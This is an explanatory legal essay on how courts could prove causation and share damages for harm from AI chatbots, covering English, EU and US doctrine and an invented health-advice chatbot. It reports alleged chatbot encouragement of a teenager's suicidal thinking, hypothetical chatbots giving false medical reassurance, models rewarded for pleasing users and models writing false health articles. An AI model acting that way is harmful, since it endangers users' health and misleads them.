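In August 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published its final legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers unintended harm. It is an expert view of the existing law and does not bind judges. It contains no special causation rule for AI.

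According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects the but-for test to remain workable in many cases. The test is hard to apply when nobody can reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a company kept no records or because the system behaves unpredictably. If evidence is missing partly because the defendant failed to keep information, a court may draw inferences against the defendant or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Chatbot makers therefore have a reason to preserve their logs and old model versions.

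The taskforce also suggests experiments that run an AI system with different inputs or guardrails. In the chatbot example, an expert could give the claimant's messages to the same model a thousand times with a stronger instruction to recommend a doctor. If 950 of the answers recommended one, that would be good evidence that the chatbot would have told her to see a doctor, but it would not show whether she would have gone.

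Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* that the final version added a discussion of material contribution to damage. In its example, two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. The principle matters most if either discharge would have been enough alone. If both were necessary, each is already a but-for cause, and the claimant does not need the principle. A chatbot user could rely on the principle if the chatbot and a clinic both wrongly delayed her treatment and the combined delay made her illness worse. She would still have to show that the chatbot's advice caused some of the delay.

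The statement mentions *Fairchild* as an approach courts have taken when proof is systematically impossible. A&O Shearman notes that nobody has applied it outside personal injury, although some lawyers argue that courts should. An illness is a personal injury, so *Wilsher* would be the harder obstacle for the chatbot's users.

### Private lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known private suits over chatbots concern suicide and severe mental distress. In these cases, a chat log can show what the user wrote, what the chatbot answered and how the user replied, sometimes over months, whereas a chemical in a toxic-exposure case leaves no record of what it did on a given day.

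In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide relied heavily on such a log. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

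Earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim like this, because wrongful conduct need only be one cause of the injury. But the illness makes the but-for question harder to answer, because a person already at high risk might have died without the chatbot, and the log records only the conversations that took place. The log can also be misleading. Many people discuss suicidal thoughts with chatbots, and some would die whatever the answers were. Their logs could contain disturbing exchanges that did not affect the outcome, while nobody sues over conversations that helped someone stay alive.

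American courts have often treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of responsibility, though they make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental condition that led to it. A court could therefore find that a chatbot was a but-for cause of a death and still not hold its maker liable. In the invented example, the maker could similarly blame the user's choice to cancel an appointment, but reassurance that a symptom is harmless is likely to cause that choice.

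Population studies would help with some of these problems. If researchers knew how often similar people with and without access to a chatbot attempted suicide, experts could at least say how common attempts were without one. They would still need the chat log to decide whether a chatbot caused a particular person's attempt.

The main suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, ended without a decision on causation. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Defendants may settle to avoid the cost of a trial or the risk of a large award, so a settlement is poor evidence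 that a chatbot caused a death.

### The Los Angeles social media verdict

A Los Angeles jury did decide a related question in March 2026. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. claimed that the design of Instagram and YouTube had drawn her into compulsive use as a child and damaged her mental health. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed other causes, including her difficult family life. The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

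California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause, so jurors can accept that a claimant had earlier problems and still find for her. The verdict shows that a jury may find specific causation from personal history and disputed expert evidence when a psychological injury has many plausible causes. However, it concerned one woman's history and did not involve chatbots, nor did it establish how much social media raises the risk of depression among young people.

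### Presumptions of causation in the European Union

The European Union has made some of these claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Claimants need not prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

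Article 10 contains two presumptions of causation, both of which the defendant may rebut. A court must presume the causal link if the claimant has proved the defect and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. A court must also presume the link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

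A claimant whose risk rose by 30% would probably gain little from the presumption for difficult cases if she had only the group figures. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, but a court would have to stretch the word to cover a 23% probability of causation. If a chat log also supported her claim, she might not have to meet her national court's usual standard of proof.

The presumption for typical damage could help her more, because it sets no minimum relative risk. If she proved that the chatbot was defective because it wrongly reassured people about an early symptom, an illness that became serious because it was treated late would be typical of that defect. A user who had only asked the chatbot for recipes would have little basis for the same argument.

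Proving the defect may be the harder part. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot maker could argue that its answers are information too. The claimant could reply that her complaint is about the software that produced them.

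If she won that argument, the maker would have to rebut the presumption, and it would probably cite the attributable fraction of 23%. A court that treated this fraction as the probability of causation might find that the chatbot probably did not cause her illness. But if the fraction is only a minimum, the true probability could be anywhere from 23% to 100%, and the group figures alone would not rebut the presumption.

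## Compensation for a lost chance

A user who can show only a 23% probability that a chatbot's bad advice caused her illness loses under the ordinary standard of proof. If the advice had come from a doctor, some courts would award her part of her damages under the loss of chance doctrine. This doctrine compensates patients in proportion to how much a doctor's carelessness reduced their chance of a good outcome.

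Judges developed the doctrine for patients who were likely to die anyway. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of dying of cancer even with good care, a careless diagnosis raises this to 100%, and he dies. Out of 100 such patients, 60 would have died anyway and the mistake killed the other 40, so his family can show only a 40% probability that it killed him. They could never use survival statistics to show a probability above 50%, because the mistake would have to more than double his risk of death, and a risk that starts above 50% can't double. Without the doctrine, doctors could treat such patients carelessly and never owe damages for a death.

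### Two English refusals

In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy fell out of a tree and injured his hip. The hospital missed the injury for five days, and he became permanently disabled. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the fall had already destroyed too many blood vessels for anyone to save the joint. He awarded the boy £11,500, a quarter of full damages, for the lost 25% chance of saving it.

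The House of Lords unanimously reversed this award. The state of the blood vessels after the fall was a past fact, so the judges decided it on the balance of probabilities. They found that too few vessels had probably survived, so in law prompt treatment could not have helped and the boy had not lost a chance of recovery.

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and a nine-month delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Among 100 such patients, the delay would raise the number of deaths within ten years from 58 to 75. The relative risk is about 1.3, the same as the invented chatbot's, and the 17 extra deaths are 23% of the total. The House of Lords rejected Gregg's claim by three votes to two.

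Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought *Hotson* was different because anyone who knew the state of the boy's blood vessels would have known whether treatment could save his hip. Doctors could describe Gregg's cancer as fully as medicine allowed and still not know how he would have responded to treatment. He would have treated the lost chance as damage in cases like Gregg's. He called the existing law rough justice, because a patient whose chance of recovery fell from 60% to 40% could win damages, while one whose chance fell from 40% to nothing could not.

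This comparison makes the existing law look more generous than the statistics justify. If 60 of every 100 patients die after the mistake and 40 would have died without it, the mistake caused 20 of the 60 deaths, or one third. A court that took into account that the patient died would find that the mistake probably did not cause the death.

English courts award damages for some lost chances. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman won damages because the organisers of a beauty contest had wrongly deprived her of the chance to be one of the winners. Lord Nicholls thought it indefensible for the law to protect a chance of financial gain but not a chance of survival. Baroness Hale, in the majority in the House of Lords, replied that losing an economic chance is a kind of economic loss, but losing a chance of avoiding an injury is not a kind of injury.

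Lord Hoffmann, also in the majority, saw no principled way to limit the doctrine. Gregg's lawyers suggested confining it to claimants who had also suffered some physical injury, such as the spread of his tumour. Lord Hoffmann replied that courts would then have to argue about what counted as an injury. He thought that without a limit, the change would cost insurers and the National Health Service so much that only Parliament should make it.

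### The American cases and their arithmetic

American states disagree about the doctrine. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) cites a 2015 survey in which 24 states had adopted some version of it, 17 had rejected it, four had deferred the question and five had not yet faced it. North Carolina's Supreme Court has since left the matter to the legislature, and Maryland's highest court has reaffirmed its rejection.

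*Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative*, decided by the Washington Supreme Court in 1983, shows why compensation is difficult to calculate. A careless delay in diagnosing a patient's cancer raised his risk of death from 61% to 75%, and he died. Pressman describes three ways to calculate the family's share of full damages. The last column shows how many deaths the defendant would pay for if the same delay affected 100 patients and the families of all 75 who died sued.

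| Method | Share of full damages | Deaths paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 100% minus the original risk | 100 − 61 = 39% | 29.25 |
| Subtraction: new risk minus original risk | 75 − 61 = 14% | 10.5 |
| Ratio: increase divided by new risk | 14 ÷ 75 = 19% | 14 |

The delay causes 14 extra deaths, and only the ratio method makes the defendant pay for 14. This method is the same calculation as the attributable fraction. Nearly all courts that award partial damages use subtraction instead. Pressman agrees with two other legal scholars, Robert Rhee and Kenneth Simons, who argue for the ratio.

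The methods give the same answer when the mistake removes the patient's whole chance. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained of stomach pains for several years before his doctor ordered tests, and he died of stomach cancer in 1999. A Massachusetts jury found that the doctor's negligence had reduced his chance of survival from 37.5% to between zero and 5%. According to Quimbee's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, the jury awarded 37.5% of $875,000, or $328,125, plus damages for pain and suffering. If a 5% chance had remained, subtraction would have given $284,375 and the ratio about $299,000.

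Massachusetts's highest court approved compensation for a lost chance in 2008. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, Chief Justice Marshall treated a patient's chance of survival as something of value, even when it is below 50 percent. Claims Journal's *Mass. High Court* (2008) reported that the court limited its decision to medical negligence.

A patient who would probably have survived with good care may also be unable to prove that negligence caused his death. Marshall (2008), in *Renzi v. Paredes*, considered a patient whose chance of survival had dropped from above 50% to below it. Pressman gives the risk of death as 42% before the negligence and 70% after it, so negligence accounts for 28 of every 70 deaths, or 40%. The jury found that the doctors had not caused the death, but the claimant received partial damages for the lost chance. Some judges and scholars wrongly assume that the problem arises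 only for patients who were already more likely than not to die.

### Whether the injury is the lost chance or the death

Courts have justified partial damages in two ways. Some say that the lost chance is itself the injury, so the claimant must prove to the ordinary standard that the doctor reduced her chance. Pressman quotes a draft Restatement that takes this view and reports that about half of the states with a loss-of-chance doctrine do too. Other courts say that the injury is the death or illness, and that they are relaxing the standard of proof and scaling damages to the probability that the defendant caused it. Pressman calls the first theory "caused loss of chance" and the second "chance of caused loss".

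The two theories differ most clearly when the patient recovers. On the figures in *Herskovits*, 25 of every 100 patients survive despite the delay. If the lost chance is the injury, each survivor lost the same 14 percentage points as the patients who died, and has the same claim. If the injury is death, the survivors have no claim. Gregg was still alive when the Lords decided his case, almost ten years after his treatment should have begun. He had already suffered his whole loss under the first theory, though he might never suffer any under the second.

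The draft Restatement takes no position on whether a patient may sue before anyone knows the outcome. Courts could require the bad outcome to happen first, but Pressman finds it hard to reconcile this with the idea that the lost chance is itself the injury. The requirement also leads to underpayment. If all 100 patients in the *Herskovits* example received 14% of full damages, the total would cover all 14 extra deaths. A court that uses subtraction but pays only the families of the 75 who died leaves a quarter of the harm uncompensated.

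Treating the chance as the injury also revives the dispute about whether a risk alone can harm anyone. The second theory avoids this question but has no obvious limit. If uncertainty about causation justifies partial damages against a doctor, it is hard to see why that uncertainty would not also justify them against a chemical company.

### Pressman's proposal to scale damages in every case

Pressman accepts that there is no good stopping point and argues that courts don't need one. The first part of his proposal, which he calls Expansion, would extend partial damages to every kind of tort, including claims over toxic exposure and defective products. The second, Symmetry, would apply them to claimants who now receive full damages, because a 70% probability of causation is not certainty either. Under this form of proportional liability, a claimant in either kind of case would receive full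 damages multiplied by the probability of causation, which Pressman calculates with the ratio method.

The proposal would have changed the results of *McBride v. United States* (1972), *Herskovits*, and the suits over the copper contraceptive device and the swine flu vaccine. In *McBride*, doctors carelessly failed to treat a heart patient in hospital, and he died.

| Case | Risk of harm | Actual award | Share under Pressman's rule |
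|---|---|---|---|
| *Herskovits* | 61% raised to 75% | Partial | 19% |
| *Marder* | 3% raised to 3.9–5.7% | Nothing | 23% to 47% |
| *McBride* | 15% raised to 30–35% | Full | 50% to 57% |
| *Manko* | Multiplied by 3.396 | Full | 71% |

Louis Manko's award of $1,171,442 would have fallen to about $826,000.

If a court awards partial damages only for weaker claims, defendants will pay for more harm in total than they caused, because they will pay a share of the damages when causation is improbable and all of them when it is probable. Maryland's highest court noticed this in 1990. It suggested that if the family of a patient who lost a 49% chance of survival receives 49% of the damages, perhaps the family of one who lost a 51% chance should receive only 51%. New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted this approach the same year, though only for medical negligence.

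Pressman admits that applying the all-or-nothing rule everywhere could produce roughly the right total compensation. A defendant who faces both weak and strong claims pays too little on the weak ones and too much on the strong ones, and these errors may cancel out. He therefore relies partly on fairness, since he thinks each claimant's result should depend as little as possible on luck. The all-or-nothing rule deters carelessness less well when defendants know in advance that most claims against them will be weak.

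The invented chatbot's maker is in this position because all 2,600 of its users' cases involve the same product and the same relative risk of 1.3. The maker therefore faces no strong claims to balance the weak ones. This makes the case for proportional liability stronger for mass-market products than for ordinary accidents.

### The rules applied to the chatbot

Suppose again that each illness costs $100,000 and that the chatbot's whole effect was due to its maker's negligence. The table uses only group figures to compare the original chatbot with a worse one that has a relative risk of 2.1.

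| Rule | RR 1.3: 2,600 cases, 600 excess | RR 2.1: 4,200 cases, 2,200 excess |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Nothing | $100,000 to each ill user, $420 million in total |
| Partial damages for weak claims only | $23,077 to each ill user, $60 million in total | $100,000 to each ill user, $420 million in total |
| Proportional liability | $23,077 to each ill user, $60 million in total | $52,381 to each ill user, $220 million in total |
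| Subtraction | $6 to each ill user, $15,600 in total | $22 to each ill user, $92,400 in total |
| Payment for risk | $6 to each of ten million users, $60 million in total | $22 to each of ten million users, $220 million in total |

The excess illnesses cost $60 million with the first chatbot and $220 million with the second. Only proportional liability and payment for risk match both figures.

Subtraction gives absurd results for a rare illness. The first chatbot reduced each user's chance of staying well by only 6 in 100,000, so a seriously ill user would receive $6. The method looks reasonable in cancer cases because most patients die. When nearly everyone at risk suffers the harm, dividing by the new risk makes little difference.

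Paying users for the risk they faced produces the right total but distributes it differently from paying for actual harm. A user who fell ill would receive $6 for an illness that cost her $100,000, and most of the money would go to people who stayed well. Pressman rejects the rule for this reason. He adds that most people exposed to a risk never find out about it. With a chatbot, however, many users could be identified from the logs.

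Even proportional liability covers only the excess illnesses, so $60 million is too little if the chatbot also hastened some illnesses or prevented others.

### Unreliable figures, small claims and payments to the wrong people

Simons supports partial damages for lost medical chances but opposes extending them to all torts, partly because the probabilities would often be guesses. Doctors have survival rates for each stage of a cancer. But if a shopper slips on an over-polished floor, no study is likely to show how much the extra polish raised her risk.

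Pressman replies that judges should examine the data in each case. They already refuse to award damages when the amount is too speculative, and he wants them to apply the same test to the probability of causation. If the figures failed that test, the court would return to the all-or-nothing rule. A plaintiff whose risk had less than doubled would therefore need sound figures to receive anything. If the risk had more than doubled, the defendant would need them to avoid paying in full.

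This is a sensible answer, but it would limit the reform more than his examples suggest. The study in *Marder* was so uncertain that the plaintiffs could well have failed the test and received nothing. People suing over a chatbot whose effects nobody has measured could also fail the test and receive nothing.

A second concern is the number of claims. If a chatbot had a relative risk of 1.01, its users would have 2,020 cases, and each ill user would be entitled to about $990, probably less than the cost of suing. For medical cases, Lord Nicholls proposed requiring that the patient had a reasonable prospect of recovery and lost a significant part of it, such as a chance of one in three or one in four. Pressman argues that partial damages could also encourage settlements, because two sides who expect between 40% and 60% of full damages have less to disagree about than two sides who expect all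 or nothing. He offers no data and leaves open whether the number of lawsuits would rise.

The remaining objection is that proportional liability makes defendants pay people they did not harm and underpay the people they did. The defence made this argument in *Gregg*. Lord Nicholls accepted its logic but thought fairness required courts to use the statistics when they had no better evidence. He also pointed out that nobody knew how Gregg would have responded to prompt treatment because the doctor's negligence had delayed his treatment.

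The chatbot example shows that the objection is serious. Suppose the chatbot caused exactly the 600 excess illnesses. Under the all-or-nothing rule, those 600 people receive none of the $60 million the maker owes them. Under proportional liability, they are still about $46 million short, and another $46 million goes to the 2,000 people who would have been ill anyway, so the total error rises from $60 million to about $92 million. In return, the maker pays for the harm it did and every victim gets some compensation. People who think damages should mainly deter carelessness will find this a good trade, but those who think damages should correct a wrong between two particular people may not.

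### Which group a claimant belongs to

These percentages depend on the group of people used to calculate them, which is known as the reference-class problem. The 23% figure comes from treating the claimant as one of ten million users. In the earlier version of the example where all the excess cases were among users who had asked about the symptom, the figure was 60% for the 1,000 of those users who fell ill and zero for everyone else.

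| Rule | Group: all users | Groups: users who asked and users who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Nothing | $100,000 to each of 1,000 people, $100 million in total |
| Proportional liability | $23,077 to each of 2,600 people, $60 million in total | $60,000 to each of 1,000 people, $60 million in total |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the choice of group decides whether the maker owes nothing or $100 million. Under proportional liability, this choice affects who receives the money but not the total, as long as the figures for each group are accurate. This is a considerable advantage when each side can find an expert to defend the group that suits it.

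The choice still matters to the claimants. Gentry argues in *Damned Causation* that courts should adjust the statistics to the claimant's own characteristics and medical history, because averages hide large differences between people. Lord Nicholls similarly asked how closely the patients in a study resembled the claimant, but also how many patients there were. These two aims conflict, because a group of users with the same age, medical history and symptoms might include only three who fell ill, too few to give a reliable rate.

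*Hotson* illustrates Perry's argument that chances between zero and one can disappear as the group narrows. Among all boys with similar falls, 25% might have kept the hip, but among those with too few surviving blood vessels, none would have. The Lords decided that the plaintiff probably belonged to the narrower group, which reduced his chance from 25% to zero.

Gentry thinks the loss of chance doctrine results from courts' confusion about statistics. She would keep the ordinary standard of proof but let the jury decide without fixed thresholds for the statistics. If an injury leaves evidence about its cause, the jury should consider that evidence along with the adjusted rate. A chat log in which the user cancels her appointment could be such evidence. Under Pressman's rule, the log could also raise the probability and therefore the damages. Gentry and Pressman disagree most when no such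 evidence exists, because Gentry's jury must still award full damages or nothing.

### A chatbot that tells a user to wait

Suppose a user with an undiagnosed disease describes an early symptom, and the chatbot carelessly tells her to wait a month. Without prompt treatment, the disease becomes serious. Her position is very close to Gregg's, but most courts that accept the doctrine would probably not apply it to her, because they limit it to medical negligence. Lord Nicholls's version would also have required the defendant's duty to concern the treatment of an existing illness. She could argue that a company offering health advice takes on a similar duty. This would be easier to argue against a company that sells a medical chatbot than against one with a general-purpose chatbot.

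Her case also depends on what people would have done. With good advice, she would have avoided the serious illness only if she had gone to a doctor, the doctor had recognised the disease, and the treatment had worked. Suppose the probabilities of these three steps are 70%, 60% and 80%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%.

English law treats these steps differently. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a solicitor's negligence deprived a client of the chance to negotiate a better deal. The Court of Appeal allowed the client to claim for the lost chance because the result depended on what the other party to the deal would have done. Lord Hoffmann explained in *Gregg* that a claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities what she herself would have done, but can recover for the chance that an independent third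 party would have helped her.

If a court applied this rule to the user, it would treat her 70% chance of going to a doctor as a certainty. The doctor is a third party, so the 60% would reduce her damages. Whether treatment would have worked is a question about her body, so after *Gregg* the court would treat the 80% as a certainty too. On damages of $100,000, the possible results are:

| Treatment of the three steps | Award |
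|---|---|
| Multiply them, then apply the all-or-nothing rule | Nothing |
| Multiply them, then pay in proportion | $33,600 |
| Apply *Allied Maples* to the doctor's decision only | $60,000 |
| Decide each step separately on the balance of probabilities | $100,000 |

She may not be able to rely on *Allied Maples*, because most successful claims for lost chances have been for financial losses. The rule also depends on who supplied the chatbot. A claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities what people for whom the defendant is responsible would have done. If her own clinic ran the chatbot and employed the doctor, the court would ask only whether the doctor would probably have recognised the disease, and the 60% would count as a certainty.

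Lord Hoffmann admitted that the distinction looks arbitrary and rests on policy. One explanation he considered is that the law treats people as having free will, while physical causes determine how a disease develops. On the day of the House of Lords decision, the legal scholar Robert Stevens objected to treating human decisions differently from physical facts, quoting an old judicial remark that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as his digestion. The distinction is especially hard to defend in the case of the chatbot's user, who needed both a doctor who would recognise the disease and a body that would respond to treatment. The bad advice deprived her of the chance to find out whether she had either.

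## Dividing responsibility among several contributors and collecting it without named victims

Several parties may be to blame when a user gets treatment too late. One company trained the model, another may have built a health app around it, and a clinic may have kept the user waiting. Proportional liability sets what a maker owes when nobody is sure that its chatbot contributed to the illness, but it does not divide responsibility among parties that all certainly contributed.

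### Causes that each account for every case

Suppose that all 600 excess illnesses in the chatbot example occurred in users with a certain inherited condition, and that neither the condition nor the bad advice could have caused them alone. Either better advice or a cure for the condition would have prevented all 600, so each cause accounts for 100% of the cases, and the two shares add up to 200%. If the illnesses also required a long wait at a clinic, the total would be 300%. Rothman and Greenland point out that such a sum has no upper limit.

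Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, which appear in fowl that have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and thinks it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and thinks the trait comes from diet. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to allocate part of the causation to genes and part to diet. Researchers could disagree about the chatbot in the same way. The illness would seem to depend on the inherited condition if everyone in a study had received the bad advice, and on the chatbot if everyone had the condition but only some used the chatbot.

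A maker can't shrink its share by listing other causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to workplace exposures. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left far less than 40% to explain. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it assumes each case has only one cause.

### Rules for dividing the bill

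A court that wants shares adding up to 100% needs a further rule. No one is liable for the inherited condition, and courts generally do not reduce damages because a victim was unusually vulnerable, so the chatbot's maker and the clinics are left to divide the damages. Suppose both were negligent, all 600 illnesses required both the advice and the wait, and damages total $60 million.

Juries often divide damages by fault. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the maker, as the Los Angeles jury did with Meta, the maker would pay $42 million and the clinics $18 million. Under this rule, a contributor who took reasonable care pays nothing. But nobody has a scale for comparing a careless training decision with an understaffed clinic, so another jury might put 70% of the fault on the clinics.

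Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that the people or companies best able to affect an AI system through monitoring, supervision and guidance should answer for what it does. Control is a useful test for identifying who could have changed the advice. It is less useful for dividing responsibility between the maker and the clinics, since each controlled its own part and both parts were necessary.

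A court could instead hold liable only the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If the maker could have prevented all 600 illnesses for $2 million and the clinics for $20 million, the maker would pay the whole $60 million. This gives the party that can prevent harm most cheaply a reason to do so, but careless clinics pay nothing, and the court must estimate what untried precautions would have cost.

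An equal split needs none of this evidence, and each side would pay $30 million. However, the result depends on how the court counts the parties. If one company had trained the model and another had run the app, a three-way split would have the clinics pay $20 million for the same conduct.

When causes can also act separately, a court could average their contributions. In Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical cancer rates, 1 person per 100,000 gets the disease each year without smoking or drinking, 4 with smoking alone, 3 with drinking alone and 12 with both. How many cases each habit adds depends on which comes first in the calculation:

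| Order of calculation | Added by smoking | Added by drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 4 − 1 = 3 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Drinking first | 12 − 3 = 9 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

The averages, which game theorists call Shapley values, add up to the 11 extra cases. The method treats contributors evenly and counts no case twice, but it ignores fault and requires rates for every combination of causes. When every cause is necessary, it divides the cases equally.

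None of these rules helps a claimant if one defendant is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she can collect everything from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Lior favours this approach where several parties jointly control an AI system.

### Developer, deployer and user

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) traces an AI system's output through five layers of human decisions. The last column shows how each layer applies to the invented chatbot.

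| Layer | Who acts | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0: objective | Investor and developer | Rewarding answers because users like them |
| 1: training | Developer | Using too few examples of dangerous symptoms |
| 2: deployment | Company offering the product | Omitting an instruction to recommend a doctor |
| 3: use | User | Deliberately getting round safeguards |
| 4: care after release | Operator and user | Ignoring reports of bad advice |

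At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the conduct was the party's own, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share the party should bear. A party is more responsible the more specifically it intended the output and the more it knew or should have known. He compares a language model to a die. The manufacturer of a fair die chooses the odds but not any particular roll. Similarly, a developer chooses how likely a model is to give various answers, but not the words each user reads.

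This suits probabilistic harm because the developer's fault can lie in how often the model gives false reassurance. It also explains why responsibility might shift between parties. If an app company removes a model's safeguards, Hilbert would reduce the developer's share and increase the app company's. A user who defeats reasonable safeguards takes on more responsibility, but one who only asks about a symptom has done nothing wrong.

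The account is better at identifying whose decisions to examine than at calculating shares. Hilbert accepts that the layers affect one another, so a court cannot simply multiply their probabilities, and that the law divides shares by a rule. He does not supply a formula. Showing that people made choices at every layer also does not show that they chose carelessly. (Hilbert has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.)

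He suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American system that makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites and puts the burden on each contributor to dispute its share. That would help a claimant who has no access to the companies' contracts and training records, but it could hurt a small app company that can't inspect the model it rents.

### When nobody knows which model was involved

All these rules assume that the court knows who contributed. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered a case where it did not know. Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and daughters of these women later sued over cancer and other injuries. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and a daughter often could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took.

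The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that harmed her. Suppose three companies had sold 50%, 30% and 20% of the drug, and it had injured 1,000 women. The companies would pay for the equivalent of 500, 300 and 200 injuries, which is about as many as each company's pills had caused. But most of the money for any one woman might come from companies that had not harmed her.

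Lior thinks this rule suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their systems use similar methods, and some injuries may appear only years later. The rule would also encourage companies to track their products. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it beyond DES, partly because it requires interchangeable products.

The rule is of little use when a chat log shows which model gave the advice. It would make other companies pay for advice their models never gave, and chatbots, unlike identical pills, differ widely. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which scores for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

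It is more tempting when the source is unknown. Suppose hundreds of anonymous websites publish AI-written articles saying that the early symptom is harmless, and nobody can tell which models wrote them. Market share could still be a poor guide, as these invented figures show:

| Model | Share of all use | False articles per 1,000 requests for one | Share of false articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 27% |
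| B | 30% | 2 | 27% |
| C | 10% | 10 | 45% |

If requests for such articles are proportional to overall use, a court using market share would hold A's maker liable for 60% of the harm and C's maker for only 10%. The court could adjust these shares by testing how readily each model writes false articles. But some models are free to download and run privately, so nobody has complete figures for their use. People also wrote some of the misinformation themselves, and whoever requested and published the articles may deserve most of the blame.

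A maker might avoid liability by showing that its model marks all its output and that the article has no such mark. Lior wants to encourage this sort of tracking. Market-share liability settles only whose product it was, so a reader would still have to prove that false articles made her ill, and a relative risk of 1.3 would not be enough by itself.

### What states must prove against OpenAI

A state can avoid that last difficulty by suing over deception or over harm to the public. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. These eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and their examples include dangerous medical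 advice and failures to discourage suicide.

OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida asked for a temporary injunction in September (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combines claims with very different requirements:

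| Claim | What Florida must prove |
|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment |
| Unfair practice | Substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |
| Public nuisance | An annoyance to the community or harm to public health |
| Negligence or defective product | Carelessness or a defect that caused damage to the state and its citizens |

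The deception claim differs most from an ordinary injury case. If an advertisement was likely to mislead people about ChatGPT's reliability, Florida does not have to show that a particular user believed it and fell ill. The unfairness claim requires injury to consumers as a group. Each violation of either kind can carry a penalty of up to $10,000 if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The negligence and product claims again raise the problem of proving causation.

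### How New Mexico won against Meta

New Mexico has already taken two of these routes to judgment against Meta, over Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. According to the state's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury had to count violations by estimating how many people under 18 would not have used the platform if they had been properly informed of the risks.

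This is a but-for test of a teenager's decision to use the platform, not of whether using it injured her. The total also depended on how the jury counted violations. MLex reports 37,500 under each of two claims, which doubled the penalty. According to Quartz, a juror said the jury's figure was an estimate of how many teenagers may have been affected. The state had sought about $2 billion, based on 208,000 monthly teenage users.

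The second part of the case came closer to measuring harm. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, analysed a survey of young people in New Mexico and estimated that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. His estimate for symptoms of depression was 26%.

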